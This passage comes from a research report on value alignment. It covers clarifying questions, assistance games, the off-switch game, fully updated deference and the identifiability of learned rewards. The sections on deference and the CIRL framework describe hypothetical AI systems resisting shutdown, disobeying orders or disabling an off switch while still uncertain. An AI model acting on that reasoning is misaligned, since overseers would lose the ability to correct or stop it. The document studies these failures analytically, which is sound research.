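Deng and colleagues trained a model to ask questions during customer-service tasks for a shop, then tested it on new tasks for the shop and on tasks for an airline. The reward was based directly on information gain. It is positive if the exchange raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal and negative if it lowers it. In the inbox example, a right answer would score log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, and a wrong one log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32 bits. With nine right answers for every wrong one, the average is 0.53 bits, the same figure as before. Deng and colleagues needed a strict simulated user for training, because an overly helpful one would reveal the goal in reply to a vague question and the model would never learn to ask a good one.

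The trained questioner raised average success across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, asking about 1.2 questions per task. With a larger model that lacked this training, the number of questions more than doubled and success fell slightly, to 23.0%. Unnecessary questions can hurt performance because they fill the conversation with material that distracts the agent.

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 incomplete versions of tasks from an existing collection that covers three benchmarks. They ran three models on all three benchmarks and a fourth on one of them, for over 6,000 runs in total. Without waiting for the agent to ask, they inserted a message with the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the task normally took. For comparison, some runs had the complete instructions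 from the start and others never received the detail. The table gives the results for tasks that lacked information about the goal, such as what the agent was supposed to produce. Each score is the estimated probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Benchmark | Never | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (short tasks with software tools) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
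| TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, early information about the goal almost made up for the incomplete instructions, but information given at 70% of the run didn't help. Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying a goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of a run, but their other benchmarks don't support such a general rule. In the software repairs, the information still helped a great deal at 90% of the run. The office tasks were so hard that even complete instructions made little difference. The MCP-Atlas figures also rest on only 18 combinations of task and model.

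Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline to work the agent has already committed to. If 70% of its steps depended on the wrong goal and it can't undo them, the new information can help with at most the remaining 30%. So a late answer may rule out as many readings of the request as an early one, yet barely improve the agent's chance of success. For example, an agent that learns near the end of its run that the user wanted a different report may know exactly what it should have written, but too late to write it.

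In another 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, the agents could decide whether to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in only 3%, even though GPT-5.2 asked more often. Claude may have asked better questions, but this comparison can't show that because the models differ in too many other ways.

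### What an observer learns about the assistant

An assistant that aims at the user's approval would also have good reason to recover a hidden detail, because someone who asks for the 2019 figure and gets a total for two years is unlikely to be pleased. Either standing goal likewise gives the email assistant a reason to ask about the landlord's letter.

Suppose an observer thinks it four times as likely that the assistant aims to do what the user wants as that it aims for approval. The observer then sees it ask its question and leave the next such letter at the top. If an assistant with either goal would do this with probability 0.95, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and a hundred more exchanges of the same kind would not change them. The assistant has gained about half a bit of information about the user, but the observer has learned nothing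 about which of these two standing goals the assistant has.

The exchange may still tell the observer something about the assistant's task goal. If the assistant then leaves the user's decisions at the top, that is evidence against the hypothesis that it is merely trying to empty the list. The experiments with withheld details support this kind of narrowing, since agents produced what the full instructions called for more often when they received an answer. But the researchers scored success at the task, and an agent with either standing goal could earn the same score.

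Clarifying questions are even weaker evidence about an agent's goals when the agent was trained to ask them. CIGAsk's rewards favor asking about ambiguous queries, and Deng and colleagues' reward favors questions that make the true goal look more probable. A model could learn to ask good questions from such training whether it cares about the user's wishes, the user's approval, or neither.

Some questions would be better evidence about standing goals, such as one that reveals that the assistant misfiled a letter two weeks ago. If, to use invented numbers, an assistant that aims to do what the user wants would ask it with a probability of 0.8 and one that aims at approval would ask it with a probability of 0.2, then seeing the assistant ask would multiply an observer's odds in favor of the first aim over the second by four. The ratio would shrink if the assistant expected the user to find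 the letter anyway, because an early confession might then win approval too.

These experiments also cannot show constitutive narrowing, in which a question helps to settle a previously indefinite goal. The researchers fixed the right answer before the conversation started and then hid it, so even a perfect score would show only that the assistant had recovered that answer.

### LaCroix's case for language

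In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2024) argues more broadly that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, or at the very least highly valuable for it. The claim is limited to robust alignment because LaCroix accepts that simple signals may be enough to align simple values.

The argument treats AI alignment as a principal-agent problem. In economics, such a problem can arise whenever one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act on its behalf. Hiring is a common example, since applicants know more about their own skills than the employer does. LaCroix argues that these problems come more from unshared information than from conflicting aims. In a standard economic model, a principal who had all of the agent's information could write a contract that made the agent act exactly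 as the principal wished, even if their aims conflicted. Two parties with identical aims can still fail if they can't communicate. For example, if one picks a number and both win a prize when the other guesses it, they will usually lose.

If missing information causes the problem, the parties need a way to share information that is flexible enough to convey complex values. LaCroix thinks language is flexible enough because people can combine words into new phrases to describe their goals in as much detail as they like.

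The alternative is to infer what people want by watching them. LaCroix objects that many different reward functions could explain the same behavior, that people don't always act in the best way to get what they want, and that in a dangerous situation there may be no time to gather enough observations. The first objection applies to the inbox, where an assistant could watch the user archive receipts for weeks without learning whether the user wants nothing overlooked or an empty list. The answer to one question about the landlord's letter makes one of these goals nine times as likely as the other. LaCroix compares the ambiguity of behavior to Kripke's puzzle about rules, although Kripke's skeptic would reinterpret an answer as easily as an action.

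This is a good argument that language is highly valuable, but a weaker one that it is necessary. Language is necessary only if there is no other way to convey complex values, and the difficulty of learning from behavior doesn't rule out every alternative. LaCroix also says language is not sufficient for alignment, because people who can talk to each other often fail to align their values.

A contract that perfectly controls an agent's behavior can leave the agent's conflicting aims unchanged. Similarly, an assistant that sought approval could act just as the user wished if it knew what the user wanted and the user could see everything it did. Telling the assistant what the user wants would then improve its conduct without changing its standing goal. To learn about that goal, the user would need information from the assistant. The assistant could describe its aims, but the user would then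 be like an employer listening to a job applicant, who has an incentive to say what the employer wants to hear.

LaCroix doubted in 2024 that language models understood language at all and saw little reason for optimism in their progress. But for some problems that arise from missing information, the argument requires only a functional grasp of language. CIGAsk's question about the year shows such a grasp, because the model recognized that it lacked a detail, asked for it, and used the reply correctly.

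### Answers that create a preference

The simulated users in these experiments already had the missing detail, but real users may have no settled preference to report. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent and questioned them about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, participants could state a preference or first ask for examples or an explanation. Nobody stated a preference on all ten without help. Participants went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation. Some may have had a preference all along and lacked only the words for it, but others probably formed one during the exchange. People also formed preferences while using the system in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), which helped them describe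 what they wanted in their feeds. The system's suggestions influenced those preferences, so the paper recommends presenting suggestions as provisional.

The email user may likewise never have thought about letters like the landlord's. In that case no candidate was true yet, so an answer could not be right 90% of the time. The question would have led the user to decide, and its wording could have affected the decision. A user who would say yes to "Should I leave these letters where you'll see them?" might also say yes to "Should I file these letters so that your list stays short?"

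## Assistance games and uncertainty about what a person wants

Developers can get an assistant to ask questions by rewarding it for asking, or they could give it a goal that asking helps it achieve. Assistance games take the second approach. The machine shares the human's reward without knowing what earns it, so it has a reason to ask what the human wants and to accept correction, even if nobody rewards it for doing either. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the game its standard definition, and some papers still call the game by that name.

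### The rules of the game

An assistance game has the following parts:

- S, a set of states of the world (for an email assistant, which messages are in which folders)
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the machine
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- Θ, a set of possible values for a parameter θ, which represents what this human wants and which only the human observes
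- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive
- P₀, a prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

The value of θ is fixed before play begins. In each round, both players see the state, act and receive the reward. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected total:

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

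The machine learns about θ by applying Bayes' rule to what the human does. This requires a model of the human that gives the probability of each action for each value of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players can play optimally using only the current state and the machine's current beliefs about θ.

In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the machine makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the machine starts out treating every value as equally likely. A human who ignored the effect on the machine would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. The machine would conclude only that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, the machine concludes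 that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.04 on their own items but gains 3.2 on the machine's, so they have a reason to teach the machine, which has its own reason to learn.

### Why deferring pays

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the same approach to ask when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine can take an action at once, drop it, or propose it and let the person approve or stop it.

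Suppose the email assistant could accept the landlord's offer of a new lease. Accepting is worth +10 if the user wants to stay and −20 if not, and the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to the user wanting to stay. Accepting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and dropping the idea is worth 0. Deferring to the user by proposing it is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 if the user reliably makes the right choice. The table shows how these values change as the assistant grows more confident that the user wants to stay. The last column gives the error rate at which deferring is no longer better than both alternatives, if the user is equally likely to approve a bad action and to reject a good one.

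| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Drop it | Let the user decide | Gain from deferring | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

For a human who always chooses correctly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain is:

gain = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

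Here U is the value of the action to the human. The gain is either the benefit the machine would lose by never taking the action or the harm it would do by always taking it, whichever is smaller. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

When the human is less reliable, the machine may do better by not deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. Designers also cannot secure deference by making a machine permanently unsure of what people want, because a machine less confident than its evidence warrants is also less useful.

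The philosopher Sven Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even a small chance of a misleading answer can make it better for a machine to act without asking. In his example, a machine is 90% sure that its owner would like an expensive hotel. Her answer might misrepresent her preference because she is lying or deceiving herself, or because the machine mishears her. If the machine puts the chance of this above about 1.2%, it does better to book without asking.

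Neth also separates deferring from learning. A machine that hears the answer and then decides for itself can't expect to do worse by listening, but it might still book the hotel after she says no. The claim that listening never hurts holds only for machines that maximize expected utility and are certain to update by Bayes' rule. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may choose not to hear the answer, because evidence can mislead.

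*Human Control* (2023) instead proves that several assumptions are together enough for a machine playing an assistance game to shut down when it should. One is that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, and another is that the machine knows everything the human has observed. These assumptions are demanding when the user only glances at an inbox once a day.

### Fully updated deference

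The gain from deferring disappears as the machine becomes certain of what a person wants, so a machine that learns well might eventually stop deferring. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, argues that this could also cause trouble much earlier.

Suppose an AI considers three possible reward functions and believes that people know which is correct. It starts to pursue one, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and concludes that one of the other two is correct. Suppose also that the AI could achieve a value of 10 by pursuing the correct function, people could achieve 6 without the AI, and a compromise between the two remaining functions would achieve 4. If the AI had to choose between compromising and shutting down, it would shut down. But it could also prevent the shutdown, study people until it knew which function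 was correct, and then achieve 10. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist the switch while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a similar limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the machine's only source of information. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, consult those, and then decide for itself.

Defenders of assistance games can reply that this outcome is harmless if the AI has learned correctly, since people would get 10 instead of 6 by their own standards. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) make a related case for sometimes disobeying, proving that a robot that infers what people want from their imperfect orders can do better than one that simply obeys. If its model is correct, the robot eventually follows only the good orders.

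Arbital objects that nobody knows how to write a prior that would reliably lead an AI to the right values, though it accepts that an AI with such a prior would not need an off switch. An AI whose prior leads it to other values will eventually behave as if its designers had given it the wrong reward function from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. The AI is unsure which color that is and would presumably welcome an answer.

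Another reply is that no real machine will be fully certain, so its remaining doubt could keep it deferential for as long as people need. But in the lease example, an assistant that is 99% confident stops deferring to a user who makes mistakes more than 2% of the time. Neth argues that this defeats the purpose of the off-switch game. The game was meant to spare designers from specifying the right reward function, but whether the machine defers depends on its prior, which is presumably just as hard to specify.

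I think this leaves deference as a secondary issue.

The machine stops deferring only when it no longer needs to, provided its prior and its model of people are right. If they are wrong, it stops while it is still mistaken about what the person wants.

### A fixed description and what satisfies it

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot shouldn't adopt the function it infers as its own, because a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning shouldn't end up trying to get coffee for itself. In their game, the robot has a "fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human", and it gets better at this as it learns the human's reward function.

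The description "maximize this person's reward" therefore fixes the machine's standing goal, and the machine learns from interaction what satisfies that description. A correction from the email user may change the assistant's task goals, but it only gives the assistant information about how to meet its standing goal, as the corrected address does for the courier.

In this report's terms, learning within the game is evidential narrowing, and it rules out hypotheses about the person. The standard game cannot represent constitutive narrowing, because θ has a definite value before anyone acts. If a shopper forms a preference about necklines only when an assistant asks, in the model the answer still counts as a report of a preference that already existed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version in which the human's private information can differ from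 round to round, and gives efficient methods for both players to learn nearly optimal strategies. Even in that version, the human already has the information when the round's actions are rewarded.

The designer also has to interpret the description. "This person" could mean the owner of the email account or whoever is typing. The two versions would behave identically until the user's sister borrowed the laptop, when only the second would treat her instructions as evidence about its goal. "Reward" could mean what the user wants now, what they would want after thinking it over, or the rating they give. If the designer chooses the rating, the machine's goal is about the user's approval, so the approval rival is no longer an alternative to the intended goal.

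The designer's model of the human determines what counts as evidence. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. The person puts a block at the side.

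Suppose the robot models the person as someone working alone. A person who wanted the wide shape would certainly put the block at the side, while one who wanted the tall shape would do so half the time, since either block could come first. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the wide shape rises to:

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still treats the tall shape as more likely, so it puts the last block on top. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have put the last one at the side and completed the tall shape anyway, so the person can't get the wide shape whatever they do.

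Now suppose the robot models the person as choosing moves partly for their effect on the robot. Someone who wanted the tall shape could just as easily have signaled it by placing a block on top. So if the person is perfectly rational and places a block at the side, the robot can be certain they want the wide shape. The robot has the same prior and sees the same move as before, but it reaches a different conclusion and builds the right shape.

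The robot can't learn which model to use from the person's move, because it needs a model to interpret the move. A designer could include both models in the prior and let the robot learn which one fits, but would still have to specify what each model predicts and how likely it is to be true. The robot can learn to revise anything the designer treats as a hypothesis, but not the framework that defines the hypotheses and what counts as evidence for them.

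### When the true reward is outside the prior

A prior can also leave out what the person wants. Suppose the email assistant assumes that the user wants either nothing overlooked or an empty list. It expects the user to move 90% of filed messages back to the list in the first case and 10% in the second. But the user actually wants only personal mail on the list, and 60% of the filed messages are personal.

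After 100 messages, the user has moved about 60 back and left 40. Each message moved back multiplies the odds in favor of "nothing overlooked" by 9, and each one left in its folder divides them by 9:

odds = 9⁶⁰ / 9⁴⁰ = 9²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁹

The assistant is now almost certain of something false, and it has almost no reason to ask questions, since their value depends on its uncertainty. More data of the same kind would only make it more confident. Including the true reward among those it considers would prevent this particular failure, although other rewards might still fit everything the user does.

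Milli and colleagues show that a machine can also refuse good orders when its hypotheses about what a person wants leave out the true one. Suppose an assistant's model allows only that the user likes shorter lists or likes longer ones. The user has 100 messages and orders it to archive the 50 receipts. Archiving all 100 would be better if the user likes shorter lists, and archiving none would be better if the user likes longer ones, so the assistant treats the order as a mistake and never follows it. They find that robots are less obedient than they should be when their models omit features people care about, and more obedient when their models include irrelevant features. They recommend erring toward including too many features rather than too few.

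*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017) gives an example in which the fault is a programming error. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The faulty machine has a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so it values the risky action at either 2 or 54. It can learn θ from the human's orders, but it rates the risky action above the safe one whatever θ is, so it also ignores an order to shut down. In this example, hard-wiring the machine to obey shutdown orders makes the game worth playing again, unless the machine can avoid the situations in which the human could give the order.

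A robot can sometimes detect that its model of a person's preferences is wrong. Milli and colleagues note that one common way of estimating those preferences should lead a robot to almost always obey the first order it receives. If the robot instead calculates that it should disobey, its model is probably missing something, and it can default to obeying. This safeguard is useful, but it doesn't identify what is missing. Carey adds that if a machine checks for only some kinds of error, people still won't be able to correct it when it has the others.

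### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house in an environment based on the video game Minecraft, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. The parameter θ represents the finished house. The player and the assistant each receive +1 for every correct change to a block and −1 for every incorrect one.

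PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did badly. Early in training, the assistant's guesses were usually wrong and lowered its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. From everything that has happened so far, its neural network produces a choice of action, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the block at each position in the finished house, and a prediction of the human's next action. During training, a search procedure uses these predictions to simulate the results of different actions, and the network learns to choose the actions the search selects.

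The assistant also needed a simulated human to practice with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, trained a network to imitate them, and combined the network with planning so that the simulated human built at a realistic speed. Working alone, the simulated human took 245 building actions on average and completed 90% of the house. With AssistanceZero, the simulated human took 179 actions and about 93% of the house was completed, 26% of it by the assistant. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper saved only about four actions.

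In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built a wall too high and a participant broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

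This is good evidence that a machine can narrow an enormous range of possible goals by watching someone work. But as in the experiments with withheld details, there was a right answer from the start. The researchers gave each participant a house to build, so no one had to decide what they wanted while building it.

### Whether training installs the goal

In an assistance game, the machine's goal is to maximize the human's reward, but a network trained on such a game doesn't necessarily have that goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes this point about the off-switch result, which applies to an AI that is already trying to maximize a human's utility. Getting an AI to do that is an open problem. Neth likewise notes that no part of the transformer, the design behind most language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximizing expected utility.

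AssistanceZero probably contains something like beliefs about θ. There are too many possible houses for it to have memorized a response to each, and its training explicitly rewarded accurate predictions of the finished house. It also performed just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search and let the network choose actions directly, so whatever it needs to help is in the network. Some of that may be habits, such as breaking the blocks next to one the player has just broken.

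An assistant can predict what someone is building without having the goal of helping them build it. Training selects for actions that earn reward, and several goals could have led to such actions in these sessions. The assistant might aim to complete the player's house, or to make the world look like the houses it saw in training. To tell these apart, a tester could have a player knock down a finished house to make room for a garden. An assistant with the first goal should help clear the site once it understands the plan, while one with the second should start rebuilding the house. Failing to help would be weaker evidence of the second goal, since the assistant might not recognize a garden.

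Small changes to the reward could also matter. In one attempt to improve PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed. They warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might earn more reward if it kept the human from building and placed the blocks itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. A collection of written tasks would supply the possible goals, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. They argue that this would reduce the incentive to deceive, since fooling the simulated user would not fool the judge. But the reward in this game is the judge's verdict. If the judge consistently overrated confident summaries, training would favor assistants that wrote them, and an assistant that aimed at the verdict could earn at least as much reward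 as one that aimed to help.

The alternative is to put the structure of the game in a program around the language model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do this in REVOIR, the system that weighs asking a question against acting and being corrected. They compared it with language models that reasoned freely about whether to ask. Once users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods tested on the same small model needed more. With GPT-5.4-mini, more reasoning effort generally led to fewer questions, apparently because the model spent the effort on composing its answer. Larger models may do better, but these results provide no evidence that ordinary training had taught the models the reasoning an assistance game requires.

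Anyone can read an explicit program to see what it is designed to maximize. In REVOIR, however, a language model still proposes what the user might want, predicts how the user would reply, and scores how well each action would satisfy the user. The program's calculation is only as good as those judgments, and reading the program does not reveal what goals, if any, the language model has when it makes them.

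## What unlimited answers could and could not identify

A machine in an assistance game keeps learning about the person's reward as long as the person keeps acting and answering, but it can never distinguish between reward functions that lead to exactly the same actions and answers. Reward ambiguity is the set of reward functions that the machine could not tell apart even with unlimited data from a given source. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, and some disappears if the machine asks a different kind of question. The rest remains unless the machine starts with the right assumptions about the person.

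### Data as a function of the reward

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each source of data as a function f. It takes the true reward R* and returns everything the source would eventually produce. If the source is a person's choices, f(R*) is that person's policy, the rule that gives their action in each situation. If the source is a series of comparisons, f(R*) is the resulting ranking. A learner that sees f(R*) could settle on any reward R′ that would have produced the same data:

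f(R′) = f(R*)

Suppose an important letter arrives, and the user can file it or leave it at the top of the list. Filing it shortens the list, which is worth 2 immediately. If the letter stays at the top, the user answers it the next day, which is worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving it there is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the user leaves it there.

Suppose a rival reward gives 11 immediately for filing the letter and −10 the next day for having it in the folder. Filing is then worth 11 − 0.9 × 10 = 2, and leaving the letter is still worth 9. The rival seems to describe someone who loves filing and regrets it the next day, yet this person would treat the letter exactly as the user does.

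The rival comes from potential shaping. This transformation assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, the potential is 10 when the letter is in the folder and 0 otherwise. Filing therefore adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward, and the next step subtracts 10, which is worth 9 after discounting. Over any complete history these terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every option. So potential shaping can change the reward at every step without changing the best policy.

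### Watching choices and asking for comparisons

Two rewards can differ in a more worrying way and still lead a person to make the same choices. Suppose the user forgets half of the letters left at the top, an answered letter is worth 10, a forgotten one is worth 0, and delays don't matter. Leaving a letter at the top is then worth 5 on average, so the user prefers it to handing the letter to a sister, which is worth 4 for certain. If a forgotten letter were instead worth 10 and an answered one 0, leaving it would still be worth 5 on average, so someone who hoped to forget the letter would make the same choice. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same.

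The machine can never rule out this rival by watching the user, but it could by asking one question: whether the user would rather answer the letter or forget it.

Researchers often assume that people make such comparisons with some noise. If two histories have total rewards G(A) and G(B), a common model is:

P(the person prefers A) = exp(βG(A)) / [exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B))]

A larger β means fewer errors. With β = 0.3, the user would choose answering the letter (worth 10) rather than handing it over (worth 4) about 86% of the time. A machine that knew β could work backward from this percentage to the difference of 6. If the user never made mistakes, the machine would learn only that answering is better, which would also be true if the difference were 1. Unlimited noisy comparisons can therefore reveal more than unlimited perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily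 on the exact form of the noise, and real people's errors may not have that form.

How much better one outcome is than another matters when results are uncertain. If handing the letter over were worth 6 instead of 4, it would be better than leaving the letter at the top, which is worth 5 on average. But the user would still rank the three outcomes in the same order, so the machine couldn't tell which action is better from a perfect ranking alone. It could instead ask whether the user would rather have the sister handle the letter or take an even chance of answering or forgetting it.

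The table shows what unlimited data of each kind leaves open if the person behaves exactly as the model assumes.

| Source of data | What it leaves open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of someone who takes all and only the best actions | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Choices of someone who makes noisy errors | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
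| Perfect rankings of complete histories | At least the scale of the reward, some potential shaping, and rewards for events that never occur | Not always |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Some potential shaping, and rewards for events that never occur | Yes |
| Perfect choices between gambles over complete histories | The scale of the reward, some potential shaping, and rewards for events that never occur | Yes |
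| Noisy comparisons of parts of histories | Rewards for impossible events | Yes |

The last kind of data can even expose potential shaping. If asked about only the first day, a user who gets 11 from filing would choose to file more reliably than a user who gets 2.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that if each of two sources rules out something the other leaves open, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either alone. They add that most sources seem to leave similar things open as long as the environment stays the same. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two practical reasons to ask for feedback: people can judge behavior they couldn't demonstrate, and what they demonstrate is often not what they would want a machine to do.

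### When leftover ambiguity is harmless

A machine usually needs the reward for some purpose, such as finding the best policy. If g is the function that takes a reward and returns what the machine needs, the leftover ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data gives the same result:

f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*)

Skalse and colleagues call this ambiguity tolerance. An assistant that learned the shaped reward would still leave letters at the top, though it would be wrong about why the user leaves them there.

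Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a person's choices fit the standard noise model, all the rewards that remain possible rank every policy in the same order, provided the environment stays the same. If the person always acts optimally, the remaining rewards agree on the best policies but usually not on the order of the others. A machine that finds only a fairly good policy then can't determine which of its mistakes are serious.

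The ambiguity can also become harmful when the environment changes, because two rewards that agreed on everything the assistant had seen can then disagree. Suppose the user's phone starts sending reminders, and the user now answers 90% of the letters at the top. Leaving a letter there is worth 9 on the true reward but only 1 on the rival that favors forgetting. An assistant that had learned the rival would instead hand the letter to the sister, which is worth 4.

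A different discount factor can cause the same problem. In the filing example, leaving the letter is worth 5 at a discount factor of 0.5. Filing it is still worth 2 on the true reward but 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 6 on the shaped reward, so an assistant that had learned the shaped reward and planned with this discount factor would file the letter.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. For all three standard models of behavior they study, the data can't guarantee the right policy if the new environment responds any differently to actions, or if the discount factor changes and the timing of rewards can affect decisions. Even a tiny change can leave candidates as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows. This is a worst-case result, and a learner's default assumptions may still lead it to a sensible candidate. The result for changed environments also assumes that the reward can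 depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself, which makes S′-redistribution possible.

### Choosing the environments

When an agent's behavior in one environment fits too many possible goals, a learner can observe it in several. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study an experimenter who chooses the environments and observes how an agent behaves in each. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y, which lies on the way. The experimenter can move the walls to find out which is true, and might discover that the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

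If the experimenter can create any environment, a few are enough to work out how much the agent values each state. Suppose there are 1,000 states. The experimenter first sets up 500 choices between pairs of states, all within one environment, and keeps the states the agent prefers. Repeating this with the preferred states finds the best state in about 10 environments, and another 10 find the worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent at some α, the state is worth 1 − α on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). For example, the user would be indifferent between handing the letter to the sister and a gamble with a 60% chance of a forgotten letter and a 40% chance of an answered one, so handing it to the sister would be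 worth 0.4.

Each new environment halves the remaining range of α for all the states at once, so seven more environments determine every value to within 0.01, for a total of about 27. The number needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

Even this experimenter can't determine the scale of the reward or a constant added to the reward in every state. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce the same behavior in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard these as two ways of writing the same incentives, which seems right, because the agent is after the same thing in both. The experimenter also can't rule out that every state has the same reward, because an agent with nothing to gain could behave in any way.

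Real experimenters have less freedom. In a maze, they can build walls but can't make a single step carry the agent from one corner to the opposite one. Amin and Singh simulated agents on a 10 × 10 grid with one square worth 10 and five worth 1. Even the best single-environment method misjudged the value of some square by more than 5 on average. Amin and Singh also give a method for choosing informative environments from a limited set, which needs more environments than the best possible method by only a logarithmic factor.

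These results bear on assistance games. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the human in such a game can actively resolve the machine's uncertainty, but that the reward can remain ambiguous because the original version takes place in a single environment.

Amin and Singh's proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the state it is in. Real users forget letters and put off unpleasant ones, so a machine also has to work out which parts of their behavior are mistakes.

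### Reward and decision procedure together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two unknowns. One is a reward R, and the other is a planner p, the procedure that turns a reward into behavior and so includes all the person's biases. The machine sees only the resulting policy:

π = p(R)

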